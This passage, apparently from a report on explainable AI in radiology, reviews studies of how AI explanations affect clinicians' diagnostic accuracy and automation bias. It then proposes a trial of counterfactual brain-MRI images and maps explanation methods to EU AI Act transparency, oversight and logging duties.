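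More detailed explanations can reduce accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without AI, then ten with each of four displays: a label, a label with probabilities, the same with the tumour's location, and the same with areas of high and low confidence marked.

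With the label alone, participants were right about 74% of the time. Adding probabilities made no difference. Adding the location lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, and so did the most detailed display, which also took longer to read and was harder to understand. Trust did not change significantly, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the fall in accuracy.

However, all participants saw the displays in the same order. They may have been tired by the end, or the later images may have been harder. Rezaeian and colleagues also did not report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, so it is unclear whether the extra detail made clinicians accept more errors or reject more correct labels.

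### Written explanations from language models

The newest studies replace the heatmap with text, which can name a finding and explain why it matters, as Jin and colleagues' neurosurgeons had asked. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested different explanation formats with radiologists. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press report on the study, states that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and helped radiologists judge when to rely on the model. A list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors routinely use such lists.

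This is the most promising recent result, because the radiologists became both more accurate overall and better at deciding when to follow the model. It also shows that one kind of written explanation can help while another does harm, so a developer can't assume that a new format will work because an older one did.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a less favourable result from November 2026, in an experiment on AI advice that combines several types of data. Participants followed 69.9% of correct advice without written explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant change. Overall, explanations led participants to rely on the advice more appropriately, but only because they followed more of the correct advice. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good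 advice from bad.

Other recent studies rely on radiologists' self-reports. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists used a model that writes out its reasoning about CT scans. They reported that reading a scan and preparing a report took 13 minutes with the model, down from about 26. The questionnaire also asked whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions, but a radiologist who followed a wrong suggestion without noticing would answer no. The paper describes these results as preliminary and says that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

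Clinicians can also save time by checking less. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists said that a label alone saved them hardly any time, because they still had to reread the image to find and describe the abnormality. The full written reasoning did save time. But rereading the image is also how a radiologist would discover a wrong label, so a study that reports faster work should include wrong advice and count how often readers catch it.

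### Training, better displays, uncertainty and deciding first

These disappointing results may reflect how researchers presented the explanations, and supporters of explainable AI have suggested several improvements.

One possible remedy is to train clinicians. Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate, and Alattal and colleagues recommend training for everyone involved. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* treats oversight of AI as a core skill for radiologists and warns them against choosing whichever of several conflicting explanations fits their own opinion. Training in a particular classifier's known faults seems more likely to help than general advice to be careful, but the experiments described here did not compare trained and untrained clinicians. Medical experience offers only partial protection,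 since the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study still misjudged more than half of the cases in which they were given a wrong suggestion.

Better displays, including counterfactual images, could make checking easier, but the results so far are mixed. Prinster and colleagues' boxes were quick to use but led physicians to agree without much checking, and the most detailed display in Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment was slow and confusing. A good display has to draw attention to evidence both for and against the label.

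Showing a classifier's uncertainty might help clinicians choose which labels to check, but not when the classifier is confidently wrong. The heart attack program Alattal and colleagues studied was 97% confident about both a patient it classified correctly and one it wrongly classified as high-risk. The explanation for the wrong result listed the patient's age, irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and previous stroke, all genuine risk factors, so neither the score nor the explanation gave a doctor any reason to object.

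Research on uncertainty displays is also at an early stage. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* compares certainty scores, certainty maps and three other displays for pituitary surgery, but the surgeons saw all of them on the same still image. This comparison can show which display surgeons find clear, but not whether they would reject a display that was wrong.

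Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people without medical training relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for example by requiring an initial answer. The participants liked these versions least, which is another reason not to judge a system by user satisfaction. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study also decided first. They kept their answer 42 of the 50 times they were right and the network was wrong, but also 58 of the 94 times they were wrong and the network was right. Deciding first can make a clinician more resistant to good advice as well as bad. It also removes most of the time saving, since a radiologist has to read every scan in full.

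### A trial of counterfactual images for tumour detection

Jin and colleagues compare the testing of medical AI to the phases of drug trials. Phase I tests the model alone, phase II tests clinicians using it on simulated tasks, and phase III tests it in real clinical work. Counterfactual images of brain tumours need a convincing phase II trial, with radiologists as readers and enough wrong labels to measure how often the radiologists reject them.

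The trial could use one classifier, already audited for shortcuts, and 200 complete MRI scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The scans should include healthy brains and other conditions that resemble tumours. The classifier would have mislabelled 20 of them, missing ten tumours and raising ten false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong advice in 30% of cases, which provides more data per reader, but so many errors may make readers more suspicious than they would be in a hospital.

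The researchers have to know which labels are really wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), readers appeared to rely too much on the AI in 15.6% of cases. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images and correcting the labels of the other 27 lowered the figure to 7.8%. For the brain trial, laboratory results could confirm the tumours, and a clear scan at least a year later could confirm their absence.

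Later scans are a less reliable check on an earlier diagnosis when the condition can come and go. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined follow-up scans of patients in whom radiologists had rejected an AI's warning of a blood clot in the lung. In 30.8% of these scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was a clot. Some of those clots may have been new, so the figure doesn't show how often the rejection was a mistake. Later scans are more informative for gliomas, which do not usually disappear without treatment.

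The researchers would randomly assign the radiologists to four groups, which see:

- the label and score only;
- the label and score with a heatmap;
- the label and score with counterfactual images from the classifier;
- the label and score with equally realistic altered images from a generator that ignores the classifier.

The last group serves as a placebo control. If its readers improve as much as those shown real counterfactuals, the benefit comes from looking at the scan again rather than from information about the classifier. When the classifier reports "no tumour", readers in both groups with altered images should be able to pick a suspicious spot and see an edit there. Half of the readers in each group would record their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's label, so the trial also tests the effect of deciding first. The explanation should appear together with the label, to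 avoid the order problem in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

The main outcome would be the share of wrong labels that readers overrule. The researchers should also set in advance the largest acceptable rise in the share of correct labels that readers overrule, for example two percentage points. They should report missed tumours and false alarms separately, and record reading time, confidence and trust as secondary outcomes.

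Suppose readers reject 50% of wrong labels without counterfactuals, close to the neurosurgeons' rate, and the trial should be able to detect a rise to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 independent decisions

A reader's decisions are correlated, because some people are more sceptical than others. If the correlation is 0.1, a reader's 20 decisions on wrong labels provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Each group then needs about 56 readers, or 224 in total. Prinster and colleagues recruited almost as many physicians, but each read only eight X-rays. Recruitment could be difficult, since only 15% of the eligible people Jin and colleagues contacted took part. Several sets of 200 scans, shared equally among the groups, would prevent the result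 from depending on the same 20 errors.

Counterfactual images would prove useful for oversight if readers who saw them rejected clearly more wrong labels than both the label-only group and the placebo group, without rejecting more correct labels than the limit allows. If those readers did better than the label-only group but not the placebo group, a hospital could get the same benefit by asking radiologists to look again.

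A phase III trial could not easily replace this experiment. The classifier at the invented hospital misses five tumours in every 1,000 patients, so each group would need about 77,000 patients to yield 384 missed tumours. A hospital trial could still measure reading time, unnecessary referrals and whether radiologists open the counterfactual images during a busy shift.

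## Matching explanations to the duties of transparency and oversight

Providers will have to write their documentation before anyone has tested counterfactual brain images in a large trial. For example, a provider might sell a CNN that labels adult brain MRI scans "tumour" or "no tumour" and can produce counterfactual images, for use where radiologists read every scan. The provider would prepare a file for the notified body, and much of it would also go into the hospital's instructions for use.

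The table lists six duties and the evidence that could meet them. The duty to inform patients comes mainly from data protection law and national medical law, and the others come from the AI Act.

| Duty | Evidence that could meet it | Part a counterfactual image can play |
|---|---|---|
| State limits | Error rates for patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, listed by scanner, tumour type and patient group | None |
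| Support interpretation | The threshold, how often scans with a given score contain a tumour, and tested explanations | Strong, for one output at a time |
| Detect malfunction | Audits for shortcuts before sale, and comparison of labels with later diagnoses during use | Partial |
| Resist automation bias | Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong labels | None so far |
| Let staff disregard the output | An override in the software, and staff with the authority to use it | Partial |
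| Inform the patient | A plain account of what the software did, how the doctor used it and who can answer questions | Partial |

Counterfactuals cannot provide a classifier's error rates, because each one describes a single output. A classifier that misses 5% of tumours and one that misses 30% could produce equally clear counterfactual images. Counterfactuals also cannot show that the classifier suits a new scanner. Checking this requires scans from the new scanner with confirmed diagnoses.

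Counterfactual explanations are most useful for interpreting a single output, provided the method has passed the tests described earlier. A stable edit shows one change that would have altered the label, but it does not justify the diagnosis. If removing a bright area changes "tumour" to "no tumour", the area affected the label, but it could still be a glioma, an abscess or an old stroke.

Edits can reveal some malfunctions, such as a classifier that depends on the eyes. They would probably not reveal a slow rise in missed tumours after a scanner upgrade, which the hospital would notice only by following up its patients.

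The provider should not present counterfactuals as its safeguard against automation bias, because nobody has shown that they lead clinicians to overrule wrong labels more often. There is somewhat better evidence for asking radiologists to record their own reading before they see the model's label.

A radiologist can disregard a label without any explanation if the software accepts her answer and the hospital supports her. A counterfactual might give her a specific reason to disregard it, but requiring such a reason before she could override the label would make oversight harder.

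### A radiologist doubts a "no tumour" label

The classifier gives a patient's scan a score of 0.31 and the label "no tumour". The radiologist has already noticed a faint bright area in the right temporal lobe. She outlines it and asks what change inside the outline would have changed the label to "tumour".

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) describes a method for this kind of request. A generator, guided by the classifier, repaints only a predefined region, which the user can draw by hand. The provider would have to train and test such a generator on brain MRI. Kelly and colleagues' method also lets a clinician choose where to edit, and it needs no generator.

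The software should run the same search on the matching area of the left temporal lobe for comparison. Suppose an 8% increase in brightness is enough to change the label on the right, but the left needs 45%. Then the classifier was probably already responding to the suspicious area, though too weakly to change the label. If 8% were enough on both sides, the scan might lie close to the decision boundary, and the result would reveal little about the lesion.

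Research on prostate cancer offers a parallel to the weak response. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) examined 22 tissue slides that a model had wrongly labelled benign. Most contained only tiny, ambiguous areas of suspicious tissue, and the model's attention maps highlighted such areas despite the benign label. The maps can therefore contain a useful local signal even when the label is negative. But all 22 slides were missed cancers, so the finding doesn't show how often the maps highlight harmless tissue on truly benign slides.

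If the label changes only when the software adds a large, very bright mass, the area's present appearance probably did little to raise the score. The area may be harmless, or the classifier may be poor at recognising faint tumours. The radiologist cannot tell which from the counterfactual, so they should not be reassured that the label takes a large change to flip.

The search may also find no successful change. It may have reached its limit on the size or brightness of the edit, as presumably happened on some of the slices where Kelly and colleagues' method failed. Or the area may not affect the classifier's output, perhaps because the software crops it out before the network receives the scan. The provider can test this by pasting confirmed tumours from other patients into the same place. If the label stays "no tumour" for several obvious tumours, the classifier probably has a blind spot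 there. The screen should therefore display "no counterfactual found within the search limits", which a hurried reader is less likely to mistake for a negative finding.

None of these results is a probability of disease. The size of the edit measures how far the scan is from the decision boundary, and converting that into a probability requires data on many patients. Suppose a small edit is enough for 60% of suspicious areas that turn out to be tumours and 20% of those that turn out to be harmless. If 5% of suspicious areas are tumours, the probability after a small edit is:

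(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

If 30% are tumours, the same calculation gives 56%. The radiologist would see the same altered scan either way. The figures of 60% and 20% are also invented, and a provider would have to measure the real ones before its software could display a probability.

Whatever the search returns, she should follow up her own suspicion. She can check the neighbouring slices, the other MRI sequences and any earlier scans, then ask a colleague or arrange further imaging if she is still unsure. She should base her report on those findings, not on the altered scan. If later tests confirm a tumour, the hospital should tell the provider. Under Article 26, it will have to do so immediately if the incident led to death or serious harm to the patient's health, according to the amended text from Osborne Clarke.

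### What to write in the instructions for use

A counterfactual should come with a statement of how far it holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant to increase her savings. She will naturally assume that saving more than the suggested amount would also work, that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. With a complicated model, all of these assumptions can be false, and she cannot tell from the counterfactual whether they are.

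The researchers define two kinds of stability. Let f(x) be the model's score for an input x, t the threshold, x₀ the original input and x_C the counterfactual. The counterfactual is stable if there are lower and upper limits l and u around it such that:

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

It is stable around the original input if there are limits around x₀ such that the same change works for every input between them:

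f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀)

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative about the model's behaviour. One kind is enough to make it informative in their mathematical sense, but the range between the limits can still be too small to be useful. They therefore propose an "explanation card" that gives the range and lists what the user may and may not conclude. The card makes the provider responsible for working out the correct interpretation.

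They designed the cards for tables of facts such as age and income. Their loan example uses a decision tree, a model simple enough for its exact limits to fit in a few sentences. Nobody could run a CNN on every image close to a brain scan, so the provider would have to test a sample of variations. The result would be evidence of stability, not proof. A card for the radiologist's request might read:

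> The classifier would have returned "tumour" if the outlined area had been 8% brighter. It also returned "tumour" in 47 of 50 variations of this edit, with brightness increases of 8–30%, shifts of up to two pixels and added scanner noise. These results apply to software version 4.2. They are not a probability of disease and do not show how a tumour would look in this patient.

The general instructions should explain how the method measures distance, which parts of the scan it may change and how often it fails to find a counterfactual. They should also list the scanners and tumour types on which the provider tested the explanations, and state that the explanations' effect on clinicians' errors is unknown.

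Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers meet Article 13, which seems reasonable because the article covers both the interpretation of outputs and the system's limits. They leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misinterpretation.

### What to display and what to log

By default, the software should show the label, the score, the threshold and a warning if the scan falls outside the tested conditions, for example because it came from an untested scanner. It should show these only after the radiologist has recorded her own impression. Counterfactuals are better shown on request, because radiologists have little time and no particular question about most scans.

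The drawback is that the radiologist will seldom ask for an explanation when she and the classifier make the same mistake. The hospital can partly compensate by having a second radiologist review a random sample of the scans that both judged tumour-free.

Every altered image should carry a permanent mark and stay out of the patient's ordinary scan archive. Otherwise, another doctor could later mistake an added mass for a real tumour.

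The AI Act will require the system to log events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. It prescribes detailed contents only for certain biometric systems, so the provider has to decide what a tumour classifier should record. A useful log would include:

- the versions of the classifier, the explanation method and any generator;
- the scanner, score, threshold and label;
- the radiologist's first impression and final decision;
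- any region she outlined, the search settings and the result, including failures.

With these records, the provider can reproduce a disputed explanation, and the hospital can count how often its staff overrule the classifier. The minimum storage period of six months is rather short for this purpose, because a missed tumour may be found only on a scan a year or more later. The hospital should keep the records longer if data protection law allows.

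### When to test the explanations again

An update can make an old explanation wrong even if the classifier becomes more accurate. The tests to repeat depend on what changed:

- After retraining the classifier, the provider should repeat all the explanation tests and rebuild any stored explanations.
- A new threshold moves the decision boundary. If it falls from 0.50 to 0.40, a scan with a score of 0.45 becomes "tumour" without any edit, so the tests of label changes and stability need repeating. The same applies to a new way of cropping or rescaling scans.
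- A new generator or search procedure requires new explanation tests, although the classifier's accuracy stays the same.
- For a new scanner, the provider should test accuracy first and then the explanations, using patients whose diagnoses are known.
- If only the wording or layout of the display changes, a check that radiologists still understand it may be enough.

The AI Act has no specific rule on retesting explanations, but it requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The instructions for use must list any planned changes. A provider that expects to retrain every year could therefore include the explanation tests in its plan for those changes, with pass marks set in advance.

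### What to tell the patient

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has published a worked example of this conversation. In ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, a hospital uses a neural network that marks possible tumours on MRI scans. A clinician first explains four things to the patient, ideally face to face:

- the rationale, meaning the logic behind the result and how the doctors used it;
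- the impact on the patient, including what happens next;
- who is responsible and can answer questions;
- the system's safety and performance.

A letter, email or app then explains the data behind the system and how fair the system is. The hospital also trains staff to consider the system's error rates, treat its result as only one part of a decision and plan how to tell the patient about it.

This structure is sensible because most of it deals with the patient's care instead of the network's calculations. The rationale is the weak part. The example relies on heatmaps and calls highlighting the flagged area an intuitive way to help the patient understand, but a "no tumour" result has no flagged area, and even after a positive result the colours may not show what the network used.

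The example does not mention counterfactuals, and the doctor whose patient has the faint bright area doesn't need one. She can say: "A computer program did not find a tumour on your scan. I looked at it myself and saw a faint area that I want to check, so we are arranging another scan." A picture of the patient's own brain with an added tumour could cause needless fear. The doctor should probably show it only if the patient asks how the program works, and explain that the tumour is artificial.

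The example has little legal weight because the guidance is good practice, not a statutory code (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *The basics of explaining AI*). ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* carries a notice that it is under review and may change because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025. In May, ICO (2026) listed an AI code of practice among its plans for 2026/27. In the autumn, the regulator was still gathering evidence for its statutory code (A&O Shearman, *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI*, 2026).

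The UK's binding rules on solely automated decisions would probably not cover a hospital whose radiologists genuinely read every scan, but the ICO's draft guidance on such decisions still offers useful advice on language. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) reports that the ICO issued the draft on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, organisations should avoid overly technical explanations of algorithms, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*.

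### Whether regulators should expect counterfactuals

Supporters of such a requirement can argue that a counterfactual gives a direct reason that people can contest. "The label would have changed if this area had been 8% brighter" is a specific claim about one patient's scan. A radiologist can object that the area is a blood vessel, and an inspector can rerun the edit to check the claim. An overall sensitivity of 90% gives neither anything to dispute in an individual case. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar form of explanation for credit decisions.

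*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adds that explanations of individual decisions may become more important because of the AI Act's right to explanation. That right will seldom cover a diagnostic device, so it is a weak reason to require counterfactuals for tumour classifiers. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes health systems that use counterfactuals to show how a different treatment or behaviour could change a prediction, and says they make AI easier to interpret and increase users' trust. But a patient can't act on a counterfactual that changes the brightness of her temporal lobe in a scan, and increasing trust doesn't help when the classifier's label is wrong.

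Opponents can reply that a provider could meet the requirement with attractive images that reveal little about the classifier, which might give the hospital a false sense of safety. The provider could also choose images that hide faults. In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that developers can deliberately train models whose counterfactuals are easy to manipulate. Meeting the requirement would also cost money that the provider could spend on validation at more hospitals, which would measure how many tumours the classifier misses.

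A counterfactual can be useful to an inspector even if it doesn't help a busy radiologist. A notified body could reasonably ask the provider to edit the eyes, the skull and the tumour in a set of scans and report how often the network's label changed. The notified body could choose the scans itself so that the provider could not select flattering examples. This test would cost fairly little and could reveal faults that validation misses.

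Requiring a counterfactual beside every label is harder to justify. It would add reading time for every patient, and the case for it depends on counterfactuals leading clinicians to overrule more wrong labels, which no experiment has yet shown.
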